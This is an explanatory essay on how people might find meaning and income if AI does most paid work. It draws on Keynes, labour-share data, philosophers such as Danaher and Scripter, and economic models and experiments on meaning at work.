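# Work, meaning and purpose when machines do most paid labour: what people would do and how it could be financed

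## Keynes's question and the terms needed to answer it

If machines did most paid work, people would need another way to fill their days and another source of income. Economists and philosophers have worried about both for about two centuries, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the worry. Modern discussion usually starts from a short essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes first gave it as a talk to small societies at Winchester and Cambridge in 1928, then as a lecture in Madrid in June 1930, and published it that October, during the Great Depression.

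Most of the essay's argument is about compound growth, although people remember it for the fifteen-hour week. Keynes supposed that the stock of capital (houses, machines, transport) might grow by 2% a year, which multiplies it roughly sevenfold in a century, and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher by about 2030, which requires average growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. His prediction was conditional on there being no important wars and no important rise in population. Both happened, but incomes in Britain and the United States still rose by about as much as he expected.

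Higher incomes do not shorten the working week by themselves, since people can spend all the gains on goods. Keynes therefore divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit. His forecast depends on absolute needs being satisfied, after which people would prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. So far they have done this far less than he imagined, and the average week in American private payroll jobs is still 34.4 hours.

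Keynes's fifteen-hour week was also more a proposal for rationing the remaining work than a prediction of how much would remain. He thought that most people would need some work to be content, and that three-hour shifts, with jobs shared as widely as possible, might "put off the problem" of leisure "for a great while". He reasoned that the struggle for subsistence had shaped human instincts from the beginning, so solving it would take away mankind's "traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was his impressions of two groups he had observed. Wealth had relieved the wives of prosperous men of their household tasks, and many of them had found nothing better to do. The idle rich, whom he called an advance guard for everyone else, had mostly "failed disastrously". Both groups differed from the general population in much besides their free time,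 but looking at people who already live without needing a wage is still the main method researchers have.

Keynes wrote much less about who would own the machines. He assumed that people would be eight times better off on average, but an average can rise eightfold while wages stand still. *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradations Then and Now* (Shiller, 2019) recounts that David Ricardo had recognised this problem in 1821, when he saw that new machinery could raise the income of landlords and capitalists while making labourers redundant. Shiller, an economist at Yale, traces the fear through several waves, including a surge of writing about "technological unemployment" in the 1920s and 1930s and another about "automation" in the 1960s. In 1963 Robert Theobald, a once-famous economist, asked how everyone could both find purpose and have a right to resources. Permanent mass unemployment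 did not follow any of these scares, and new tasks appeared as old ones disappeared. However, Shiller warns that no theorem in economics guarantees that new tasks will keep appearing.

### Jobs and wages in late 2026

AI systems now write software, analyse documents and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, but their effect on total employment is hard to detect. In the United States, unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of more than 90,000. The cut was not statistically significant, since the threshold is about 122,000 jobs according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

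Most adults of working age still have jobs. The economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts the employed share of people aged 25 to 54 at 80.7%. He also notes that the labour force grew by 337,000 over the year on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' experimental series, which corrects earlier years for new population estimates. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million, which might suggest that people were giving up on work. Berger attributes most of that decline to the bureau's practice of adopting new population estimates each January without correcting earlier years in its main series.

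Income has shifted more visibly than employment. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital and land. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for the business sector by dividing workers' compensation by the value of output. On this measure, the share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to popular.info's *a new low for american workers*. The latest published level, 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, is the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The index version fell a further 0.7% in the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026). The Commerce Department's figure is lower, at 49.6% in the third quarter, because it divides employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy.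 On that measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI cannot explain all of this decline, because most of it came well before today's systems. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates its start to 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In the chart accompanying Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026), the share has been mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but the aggregate figures are not enough to tell. They do show that workers' share of income can fall while nearly everyone who wants a job has one. The question of who pays could therefore become urgent before the question of how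 people would spend their time.

Forecasts differ widely. The economist Betsey Stevenson's *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* collects some of the boldest, including Elon Musk's 2023 promise of "no scarcity" and Demis Hassabis's 2025 promise of "radical abundance". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks generally.) Daron Acemoglu is among the economists who expect modest or gradual effects, but his paper dates from January 2025, before the systems of 2026 existed. Berger, writing on 4 December 2026, forecasts slow job growth and gently falling unemployment into early 2027. This forecast is the best informed about current conditions, but it covers only a few months.

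### Paid work and everything else

Paid work is activity done for a wage, salary or fee, and in this debate "work" alone normally means paid work. Non-market activity is useful or valued activity that nobody buys at a price covering its cost, such as caring for a parent, volunteering, basic research and much art. The same task can be paid work for one person and not for another, such as looking after a toddler, which a nursery worker does for a wage and the toddler's father does unpaid.

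Official statistics draw nearly the same line, which affects how the end of work would appear in them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as employed if, in the survey week, they did any paid work or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. To count as unemployed, a person must have no job, be available for one and, unless awaiting recall from a layoff, have looked for one in the past four weeks. Someone who stops working because she no longer needs the money is therefore left out of the unemployment rate. In October 2026 about 105 million Americans aged 16 and over were outside the labour force, and only 6 million of them wanted a job. The other 99 million or so, more than a third of the adult population, neither had paid work nor wanted it. Many are retired, studying, caring for someone or ill. Living without a job is already ordinary, though mostly at particular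 ages and for reasons that other people accept.

### Three situations that debates confuse

A "world without work" can mean several different things. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, distinguishes scenarios by whether work is available, whether anyone needs it, and how evenly the change affects people. Three of these scenarios matter most, and a 45-year-old translator whose trade has been taken over by software can illustrate all three.

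Under uneven job loss, she has no job while her partner, her neighbours and most of her friends still go to work. She loses her wage in a society that still expects healthy adults to have jobs. Today's unemployed are in much the same position, so research on them applies most directly to this case.

In a work-optional society, everybody's income covers their material needs whether or not they work, and jobs still exist. The translator could stop working, retrain, or translate two mornings a week because she likes it. People who retired by choice or won large lottery prizes come closest to this, although they too live among others who have to earn a living.

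In the remaining case, neither she nor anyone else can find paid work, because machines do every task for less than a person could live on. Her income might be generous or wretched, depending on politics. Like unemployed people today, she has no choice about working, but she has no employed neighbours to compare herself with. No existing population combines those two features, so claims about this case involve the most guesswork.

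Much of the disagreement about life after work comes from applying evidence about one of these cases to another. Depression among laid-off factory workers is weak evidence against a work-optional society, since those workers did not choose to leave and still had bills to pay. Contented pensioners are equally weak evidence that redundancy won't harm the translator. Chan and colleagues conclude that whether people chose to stop working matters greatly for how they fare afterwards, and the cases differ in whether people have that choice. A country could also move from one case to another, and it might go through decades of uneven job loss before reaching anything better.

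### What it means to be doing well

Researchers who ask whether people are better off without work measure at least three things, and the results can conflict. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually from 0 to 10. Momentary mood is how good or bad a person feels during an activity or on a given day. One common method is to ask people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings in each. Sense of purpose is a person's report that their life has meaning or direction.

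Suppose a man of 58 lost his job when a warehouse automated. He rates his life 4 out of 10 because he had expected to be a supervisor by now. He rates his mood yesterday as good, since he slept late, fished and cooked, and none of it was as unpleasant as a night shift. He also reports a strong sense of purpose because his grandson lives with him and depends on him. Measuring only his mood would suggest that the layoff did him no harm, while measuring only his life satisfaction would suggest that it harmed him badly. Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, but had about the same average mood because they had more hours of leisure.

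Purpose also comes apart from satisfaction when incomes rise, which bears directly on Keynes's forecast. Across countries, Stevenson finds that average life satisfaction follows the logarithm of income per head, with a correlation of roughly 0.8:

life satisfaction = a + b × ln(income)

On this pattern, every doubling of income adds the same amount, b × ln 2, to satisfaction, whether a country starts rich or poor. Keynes's eightfold rise is three doublings, so it would add three times that amount. The pattern need not hold in any one country. Stevenson notes that the share of Americans calling themselves "very happy" has fallen since the early 1990s while incomes grew, and suggests that the very unequal gains and rising loneliness are partly responsible.

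Purpose does not rise with income as reliably as life satisfaction does. When the Gallup World Poll asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this advantage disappeared once they took religiosity into account. In 2024, Japan's government began asking people to rate their *ikigai* (roughly, what makes life worth living) from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes reported somewhat more of it, but the link was much weaker than for life satisfaction. Volunteering and community activity mattered more. Stevenson infers that income alone does very little for purpose. If that is right, a society could become as rich and as satisfied as Keynes hoped without resolving his worry about purpose.

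Paid work might supply some of what money does not. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had studied an Austrian village after its factory closed, called wages the manifest benefit of a job and listed five latent ones, which employers don't set out to provide. A job structures time, separating workdays from days off. It brings people into contact with others outside their family and gives them a shared purpose beyond their own aims. It also gives them status, including an answer when a stranger asks what they do, and requires them to be active regularly, even when they would rather not be.

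David Fryer, another psychologist, thought Jahoda had underrated the importance of money. He argued that the main harm of unemployment is financial strain, which leaves people unable to plan or to act on their plans. Peter Creed and Sean Macintyre compared the two theories among unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. An income paid without a job would then undo the largest part of the harm, but not all of it.

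### Why some studies count for more than others

That Australian result comes from a survey taken at a single point in time, which is weak evidence about causes. Financial strain may make people miserable, but miserable people may also manage money badly, or poor health may cause both. The Japanese finding has the same problem, because people who already have a sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer. Researchers still need surveys to learn what people want or believe, but people who say what they would do with a free income are predicting their own behaviour, and they may be wrong. Following the same people for years gives better evidence about causes, because researchers can compare each person's wellbeing before and after a change.

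A natural experiment uses an event outside people's control. When a whole plant closes, cheerful and depressed workers lose their jobs together, so any later difference between them and similar workers elsewhere is probably due to the closure. Researchers can use lottery wins in the same way to study the effects of wealth, at least among people who buy tickets. They have to argue that the event was unrelated to the characteristics of the people it affected.

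In a randomised trial, researchers don't need to make that case because they assign people to groups themselves, in effect by tossing a coin. With enough participants, the group that receives the job or the cash and the group that does not will be alike on average in health, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the treatment. Researchers can give people jobs or money at random but cannot ethically take jobs away, so the best evidence on losing work comes from closures.

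Even a perfect trial answers a narrower question than the one Keynes asked. A thousand people who receive a monthly payment for three years know that it will stop, and their friends, employers and relatives still organise their lives around jobs. Researchers can establish what the money did for the recipients, but not what would happen if everyone received it for life, because they have no second society to use as a control group.

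## Philosophical arguments about what paid work provides

Jahoda's latent benefits are things that jobs happen to give people. For a society that no longer needs most of its workers, it matters more whether people could get those benefits without a job. If they could, replacing wages with another income would solve most of the problem. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they have different situations in mind and partly because they make different guesses about how people would behave.

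### Four goods besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four things that people want from a job besides pay. Excellence means developing a skill and producing good results with it. Social contribution means doing something that other people need. Community means doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition means having their respect. Unlike Jahoda's list, theirs includes excellence and leaves out time structure and regular activity, probably because they were looking for things that people knowingly value.

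Each good can occur without the others, so a replacement for jobs might supply only some of them. The young Karl Marx was working out difficult ideas, but he was lonely, unrecognised and unsure whether he would be of use to anyone. A gravedigger who works alone can see that her work is necessary, although it brings her no colleagues and little esteem. People who make cheap decorations together may have community but little else. A comedian can win applause with sexist jokes that he doesn't find funny.

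Gheaus and Herzog call paid work a "privileged context" for these goods, mainly because of time. Most people have to earn a living, which takes up much of their adult lives. Excellence takes years of sustained effort, and someone with a full-time job and two small children has few hours left for it. People also cannot buy any of the four goods, so higher pay does not make up for a job that lacks them. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that as long as people depend on jobs for both money and these goods, a just society has to care about who gets each.

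That last condition limits the argument's scope. The argument applies to today's labour market, and therefore also to uneven job loss, in which a displaced translator may lose all four goods while her friends keep theirs. It does not show that people would lack these goods in a society where work is optional. Gheaus and Herzog accept that much shorter hours or a basic income would weaken their case, because people could then afford to look for the goods outside paid work. Whether people would do so, and what they would find, are empirical questions.

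### Danaher's case for welcoming automation

The philosopher John Danaher replied to Gheaus and Herzog in an essay carried by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology. He accepts their list but denies that any of the four goods depends on being paid. Taken together with Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), the argument runs as follows:

1. People can achieve excellence, contribution, community and recognition through unpaid activity, and many already do.
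2. Jobs are the main source of these goods today only because people need wages to live and so spend much of their time earning them.
3. Paid work also does serious harm, and technology is making the harm worse.
4. People with a secure income and no need of a job could spend their time on activities that suit them better.
5. Automation that frees people from paid work is therefore desirable, provided that everyone shares in the proceeds.

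Few people would dispute that people can find the goods of paid work outside jobs. Danaher mentions friends who find them in sport and hobbies, and his own blog, which nobody pays him to write. These examples show only that some people can find them there, and Danaher at least has a career as well. The claim that most people would do so if they had no job at all is much bigger, and philosophical argument cannot establish it.

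The claim about harm is more contentious, since many people like their jobs. Danaher is criticising the system they work in, not claiming that they are deluded. In that system, employers hold arbitrary power over staff, contracts are insecure, pay is increasingly unequal and the job takes over people's evenings and thoughts. He describes this as a collective action problem, in which taking part makes sense for each person but the result is bad for most of them. For example, if a junior lawyer answers emails at midnight to improve her chances of promotion and her colleagues do the same, they all lose their evenings without gaining an advantage.

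Malesic (2018), in *When Work and Meaning Part Ways*, adds cases in which jobs damage the character they are supposed to build. Content moderators in the Philippines, who watch beheading videos, reported becoming paranoid and numb to violence. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild found that flight attendants could not drop their deferential manner at home. Malesic chose these cases because they are bad, so they don't show how common such damage is. Many of the harms also look like reasons to improve jobs rather than abolish them. Malesic replies that better conditions would raise costs or lower output, leading companies to automate sooner.

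Danaher acknowledges that the harms of jobs are not enough to make his case, because someone who thought life without a job would be no better could reasonably prefer to slow automation down and reform work from within. His case therefore depends on step 4, which compares a life with a job to the life the same person would lead without one. It also depends on people having an income without a job. Danaher's earlier article, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work* (2016), expressly sets aside how the gains from automation would reach people.

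Danaher's argument assumes that people have an income. It applies well to a work-optional society, where anyone who likes her job can keep it. It applies less well when no jobs exist, because people who loved their work lose it too. It barely applies to uneven job loss, where the displaced have neither the money nor the respect that his alternatives to work require. He also worries that machines capable of ending paid work would take over science and charity, which would spoil some of those alternatives.

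Contribution looks the hardest of the four goods to replace. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, imagine machines doing most unpaid work as well as most jobs. They conclude that people could still find excellence, community and meaning, but that contribution is specific to work, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs. This includes dressing a parent's wound but not going for a jog. The conclusion follows partly from the definition, but there is also a practical problem. A retired plumber who fixes his neighbours' taps is useful to them only while they have no machine that does it equally well. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns expect some care work to remain, because it depends on human affection, and they argue that people should share its burdens equally. They also suggest that contributing might matter less in a society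 that no longer needed it.

### Pride without a job

In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) define self-esteem as taking pride in one's attainments or advantages, and describe four ways in which work supports it. People can be proud of providing for themselves and their families, meeting other people's expectations, using an ability that particularly suits them, or achieving some good beyond the job, as doctors do when they save lives.

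Cordasco and Véliz argue that governments should not hold AI back to protect this pride. They say that banning AI development would sacrifice large benefits and that rival countries would be unlikely to join in. Governments could instead allow development but forbid employers to replace people. They think that workers' pride would be undermined if they knew they owed their jobs to such a rule. People in publicly guaranteed jobs offer a partial test of this psychological prediction.

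As alternatives, they propose a life of play and a life of excellence in collaboration with machines, and they suggest civic affairs and games as sources of esteem. These would replace some kinds of pride better than others. A chess player can be proud of her skill and her standing at the club, and a volunteer who organises flood defences can also be proud of protecting the town. Neither activity provides the kind of pride felt by the janitor in an example that Cordasco and Véliz take from the political philosopher John Tomasi. The janitor's work is dull and nobody admires it, but his family lives on what he earns. Tomasi argues that this achievement disappears if the state would have provided for the family anyway.

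If Tomasi is right, a generous basic income would take away a source of pride from people whose jobs offer them few others, even if they keep those jobs. This objection applies both to a work-optional society and to one without jobs. But it rests on a claim about how low-paid workers feel, and Stevenson cites contrary research in which workers on lower incomes reported more meaning and purpose after they retired. That finding does not fully answer Tomasi, because retired people have usually already spent decades providing for others.

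### How closely work and meaning belong together

In *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2023) doubts that jobs and meaning are as closely connected as people suppose. Part of his case is historical. Plato gave artisans no role in the politics of his ideal state, Aristotle considered an artisan's life ignoble, and Thebes had a law barring anyone who had worked in trade in the previous ten years from holding office. These examples reflect an elite's opinions of people who worked with their hands. They are good evidence that a society can refuse to honour work, but they reveal little about whether the workers themselves found purpose in it.

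Susskind's survey evidence can also be read in two ways. When researchers asked adults in 17 advanced economies what gave their lives meaning, 25% mentioned their job or career, but work was still among the three most common topics in 12 of those countries. Some of the people who did not mention work may have taken their job for granted and would miss it badly if they lost it.

Susskind accepts that unemployed people are less satisfied than their loss of income would explain, but he points out that this evidence comes from societies where most adults have jobs, children prepare for jobs and neighbours judge one another by their jobs. Perhaps people find meaning in whatever occupies most of their time, which at present is work. He concludes that a job can be enough to give someone's life meaning but is not necessary.

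These arguments matter for policy because a society without enough jobs has both an income problem and a meaning problem. A basic income and a job guarantee would both address the income problem. People who prefer the job guarantee tend to assume, often without saying so, that other activities are a poor substitute for work. Daron Acemoglu is explicit, writing that good jobs, not redistribution, give people purpose. Susskind points out that a government choosing between the two policies can hardly avoid taking a view on what makes a life meaningful, a question many liberal philosophers think the state should leave to its citizens.

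Susskind's doubts are strongest where jobs have been scarce for so long that nobody organises their life around them. They are less reassuring for someone who is 50 when the jobs disappear.

### What a displaced worker loses

In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) accepts Susskind's point that people could in principle live meaningful lives without jobs. But he objects that Danaher and others treat sources of meaning as if anyone could pick them up at any time, when people build them into their lives over years.

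Losing a job is hard partly because of the surrounding society. Where a job counts as proof of worth, losing it changes how people see themselves, and Scripter quotes the sociologist Hartmut Rosa's observation that the jobless come to think of themselves as "freeloaders". The Crow, a Native American people, are an extreme case. Their way of life centred on buffalo hunting and feats of bravery in war, and both ended in the 1880s, as Malesic recounts from a study by the philosopher Jonathan Lear. Their chief Plenty Coups said decades later, "After this nothing happened." But the Crow lost their independence and their main source of food at the same time, so their history is a poor guide to what would happen in a rich society that lost only its jobs.

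The rest of the difficulty lies in the person. Scripter defends "thick subjectivism", the view that meaning comes from commitments, projects and identities formed over a lifetime. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a "ground project", an undertaking so central that it gives someone a reason to go on living. A person cannot adopt a new one just by deciding to, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem. For example, a displaced designer may agree that music is worth devoting a life to and still be unable to find meaning in it, because she has neither the training nor the interest.

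He introduces two terms for the losses that automation could cause. A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life. A "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or an occupation.

Scripter's own example is long-haul trucking, and the details here are added to illustrate the difference. A 52-year-old driver with thirty years' experience would suffer a meaning whack if his employer went bankrupt, because he would lose his routes and colleagues within a week. But other firms would still need drivers, so he could be driving again within months. If self-driving trucks instead took over gradually, with firms not replacing drivers who retired, there would be a meaning wipe without a whack. Truck driving would disappear as an occupation, but he could finish his career.

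Suppose that every firm switches to self-driving trucks within two years. The trucker loses his job, and nobody can give him another like it. The government pays him his old wage, and his town has a choir, a football club and a food bank that needs volunteers. Danaher would say that he can find skill, company, usefulness and respect in these. But he has never sung, he doesn't care for football, and he still thinks of himself as a trucker. He may come to love the food bank, but that could take years, and it will not give him back his life on the road.

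Scripter's argument holds even without permanent mass unemployment. The driver's loss is just as great if automation creates new jobs that he cannot do, or creates them a thousand miles away. Scripter suspects that a basic income will be necessary, and it would help the driver pay his bills, but it would not make him a trucker again.

Scripter limits the argument to a transitional period of uneven job loss, when many people still have jobs. He accepts that later generations who never had jobs may have nothing to grieve for. In a society without jobs, the personal half of the argument would still apply to the first generation, who would remember their old occupations, but the shame of being jobless among the employed would fade. In a work-optional society, someone who chose to stop working would have much less to complain about.

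He also accepts that some people adapt easily, so he has shown that serious loss is possible but not how common it is or how long it lasts. Those are empirical questions, and Scripter's and Danaher's arguments imply different answers. If Scripter is right, people who identified strongly with their occupation should suffer more than others when they lose it and recover more slowly, even if their income doesn't fall. If Danaher is right, most people should do well once they have money and time. Retired people provide a partial test, although most of them expected to retire and many chose to.

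### When women and men lost earlier roles

Stevenson uses two past cases of whole groups losing a central role to argue about what might come next. In the twentieth century, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food took over much of the labour that had defined women's lives at home. At first this saved women less time than it could have, because people came to expect whiter laundry, cleaner floors and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers were still doing 32 hours of housework a week.

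As housework became less necessary, many women felt that their constant activity no longer had much purpose. Betty Friedan called this "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Keynes thought he saw something similar a generation earlier among the wives of prosperous men. Friedan wanted women to keep their labour-saving appliances and build wider identities through education, civic life, creative work and, for many, paid jobs. The share of American women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Germaine Greer, who said she had not fought to move women from behind the vacuum cleaner to the board of Hoover, objected that they were exchanging one narrow measure of worth for another.

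Men's experience has been worse. Their standing had rested on physical labour and on being the family's provider. As the economy came to reward other skills and women entered jobs that had excluded them, many men lost both sources of standing. Stevenson argues that men who lost their jobs often withdrew from their other roles too, as partners, fathers, neighbours and volunteers. She concludes that societies need to give more recognition to roles outside the market, such as carer, mentor, coach and artist, before AI takes away more paid roles.

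The two histories support Susskind's claim that the sources of meaning change over time. They support Danaher's view less, because women found their way out largely through paid work, which would not be available if machines did every job. The men's case is closest to uneven job loss, but the men lost status and earnings together, so researchers cannot separate the two using history alone. Researchers can follow the same people over time to check Stevenson's claim that men withdrew from family and community after losing their jobs.

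New roles can also bring new pressures. The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, points out that American women became less satisfied with their lives during decades when their economic position improved. Because satisfaction fell among both mothers with jobs and mothers at home, she suggests that the cause was a new expectation that women have both a successful career and a successful family. She concludes that governments will find it easier to replace people's incomes than the meaning they got from their jobs. She also thinks that people without jobs might need some counterpart to wages that encourages them to pursue what matters to them.

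Recognition for unpaid roles may be hard to create deliberately. Caring for children and elderly parents is already indispensable, yet Althorpe and Finneron-Burns note that societies undervalue it as "women's work". Being useful has not been enough to give carers the status Stevenson hopes they will have.

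## Whether an activity keeps its point when a machine does it better

Stevenson's hope that carers, coaches and artists will win more recognition assumes that people will still have a reason to care for others, coach and make art. But a machine that can do someone's job can often do her unpaid activities too, so she could have plenty of time and money and still wonder what her efforts are for. Whether an activity keeps its point for her depends on whether she cares about the result, the activity itself, or being the person who achieved the result.

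### The severance problem

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, warns that automating the rest of life, unlike automating paid work, threatens human flourishing. One of the threats is what he calls the severance problem: human effort no longer causes the outcomes that matter. The argument has four steps:

1. Part of what makes a life meaningful is bringing about valuable things, such as new knowledge or relief from suffering.
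2. Machines will become better than people at producing them.
3. Machines will therefore produce most of them, and human effort will contribute little.
4. People will then lose this source of meaning, even if the outcomes are better than before.

Suppose a retired chemist volunteers in a laboratory that is searching for new antibiotics. If an AI system finds them in an afternoon, patients are better off, but her months at the bench contribute nothing to their recovery. She may still enjoy the work. Danaher also describes an agency problem. Marinescu explains it as people losing the ability to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues, which would make them passive recipients of wellbeing.

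The third step is the easiest to question, because people do not necessarily stop doing something when a machine can do it better. A woman who cooks for a sick neighbour still feeds him, even if a robot could have brought a better meal. But he no longer depends on her, since he would have eaten anyway. Severance in the strict sense happens only when the machine takes over, but this dependence can end as soon as the machine exists.

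Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm applied a similar worry to jobs that survive automation. Scripter (2024) explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that, in their view, the size of an achievement depends on four things: how valuable the output is, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort and commitment it took, and whether they acted voluntarily. Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. An "achievement gap" opens where people could once achieve something at work but no longer can. The risk depends partly on the job that remains, since someone who supervises a machine keeps more of the achievement than someone who maintains it or follows its orders. Their example of following orders is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route planned by an algorithm.

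Scripter objects that this argument could support either a weak conclusion, that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement, or a strong one, that it will remove more than it creates. The strong conclusion needs a further premise that Danaher and Nyholm do not establish. For example, an architect who no longer draws every window frame might use the time to design a better school. Scripter also thinks they misdescribe the worst cases. Collecting parcels was never much of an achievement, and the warehouse worker's main problem is that she loses autonomy when she has to follow a machine's instructions.

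Whether the strong conclusion is true depends on which tasks machines take. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares estimates of how exposed occupations are to automation with survey ratings of job satisfaction and meaning from the pay-data company Payscale. In the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs tended to be those that people found less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern was gone in the 2023 estimates, where the exposed occupations included teachers, therapists and senior executives. Different researchers produced the two sets of estimates using different methods, which may explain some of the change. Exposure also need not mean loss, since a therapist who hands over her paperwork to a machine may find the rest of her job more meaningful.

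In *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* (2023), the philosophers Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther argue that if machines took every job, people could no longer achieve valuable results through work, or even rationally intend to. They call this loss of intention a "striving gap". They still conclude that a life without wage work could be meaningful enough, though it would lose particular sources of meaning.

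### Activities that people do for their own sake

One reply to Danaher is that the point of many activities never depended on their results. Marinescu uses Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, action aimed at producing something beyond itself, and *praxis*, action done for its own sake. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great dedication and photographs trees in his free time. She argues that his appreciation of everyday things and sense of service make his life meaningful, and that his particular job hardly matters.

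Hirayama is a weaker example than he seems, because his effort does get the toilets clean. A harder test would be a case where a robot cleans them overnight and Hirayama then cleans them again. He could take exactly the same care, but his sense of service would now rest on a mistake or a pretence. So at least part of the value of his work in the original story seems to come from the clean toilets.

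*After Virtue* (1981), by the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, gives the reply a firmer basis. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child by paying her in sweets. She has every reason to cheat while she plays only for the sweets, but cheating defeats her purpose once she plays for the analytical skill and competitive intensity that chess offers. MacIntyre calls these goods internal to the practice, because people can get them only by taking part. Even a chess program that can beat the child cannot have the experience of playing on her behalf.

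Chess, choral singing and gardening keep their point when a machine does them better, but practices that also serve someone else keep it less fully. Medicine has internal goods, such as the skill of reaching a difficult diagnosis, but the patient wants to get better. If a machine diagnosed more accurately, a doctor who insisted on doing it herself for the sake of her craft would be harming her patients. The activities that keep their point best are therefore those that nobody else was relying on, so they only partly replace work for a person who wants to be useful.

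### How a machine can spoil a job it never takes

People may feel this loss while they still have jobs. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who value two things about their job besides pay: producing something useful, and knowing that the output depends on their own contribution. A credible machine can weaken the second even if the firm keeps the worker. A simplified expression, which is not Gans's own notation, captures the idea:

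value of the job to the worker = w + u + d × (1 − s)

Here w is her pay, u is the value she places on producing something useful, and d is the value she places on knowing that the output depends on her. The variable s runs from 0, when she believes nothing could replace her, to 1, when she believes a machine could replace her completely. As s rises, the last term shrinks, even though her tasks and output have not changed.

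In an example with invented figures, a translator writes patient leaflets for a hospital and could take another job worth £200 a day to her. The hospital job must be worth as much to her. She values being useful at £20 a day and being needed at £40, so the hospital can employ her for £140. Her leaflets are worth £300 a day to the hospital, so it gains £160.

A developer has a machine whose leaflets would be worth 280 and which costs 130 to run. The hospital would gain only 150 from it, so it would not want the machine even without a licence fee. Now the developer demonstrates the machine in public. The translator sees that the hospital could manage without her, and s goes from 0 to 1. She needs 180 to stay, which cuts the hospital's gain from employing her to 120. The developer can now charge a fee of 25, and the hospital will pay it. If developing and demonstrating the machine cost 10, the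 accounts look like this:

| | Before the demonstration | After the hospital licenses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the leaflets | 300 | 280 |
| Pay or running cost | 140 | 130 |
| Licence fee | 0 | 25 |
| Hospital's gain | 160 | 125 |
| Developer's gain | 0 | 15 |
| Total gain | 160 | 140 |

The developer makes 15 and the hospital loses 35. The translator moves to her other job and is no worse off, because in this example the hospital had been paying exactly enough to keep her. Society is 20 poorer, and the leaflets are slightly worse. Gans calls the effect a "meaning externality". The developer does not pay for the meaning that the demonstration destroys, and that loss of meaning creates the demand for the machine.

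Who bears the loss depends on the translator's pay. If the hospital kept her but raised her pay only to 160, and she could not easily leave, each of them would lose 20. The model also separates how well a machine works from how much public attention it gets. If the machine's leaflets were worth 320, adopting it would leave society better off despite the lost meaning. More publicity for the original machine would make the translator feel more replaceable without improving the leaflets.

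The result depends on d being large, which is open to doubt. Most employees know that another person could do their job, and many still find it meaningful. Either people care less about being indispensable than Gans supposes, or being replaceable by a machine is worse than being replaceable by a colleague.

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to the second possibility. The researchers asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to judge three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but a random half were told that an AI system had written them and the rest that a human professional had. Those told that AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations, a small effect. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer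 a slogan of their own, a relative fall of about 13%. This fall was mostly among the Dutch participants.

Both groups already had usable slogans, so the difference probably reflects something about machines in particular. But it does not fit Gans's model neatly, because participants rated the AI-labelled slogans as worse and trusted their source less, which should have made a human contribution seem more necessary. The task was also brief, and nobody's livelihood or occupation was at stake. Nikolova and colleagues note that an earlier experiment found the opposite effect on effort, although it measured persistence at a reading task. Surveys of workers have so far found little relationship between exposure to AI and job satisfaction. Gans's mechanism is plausible, but at present there is little sign that its effect is large.

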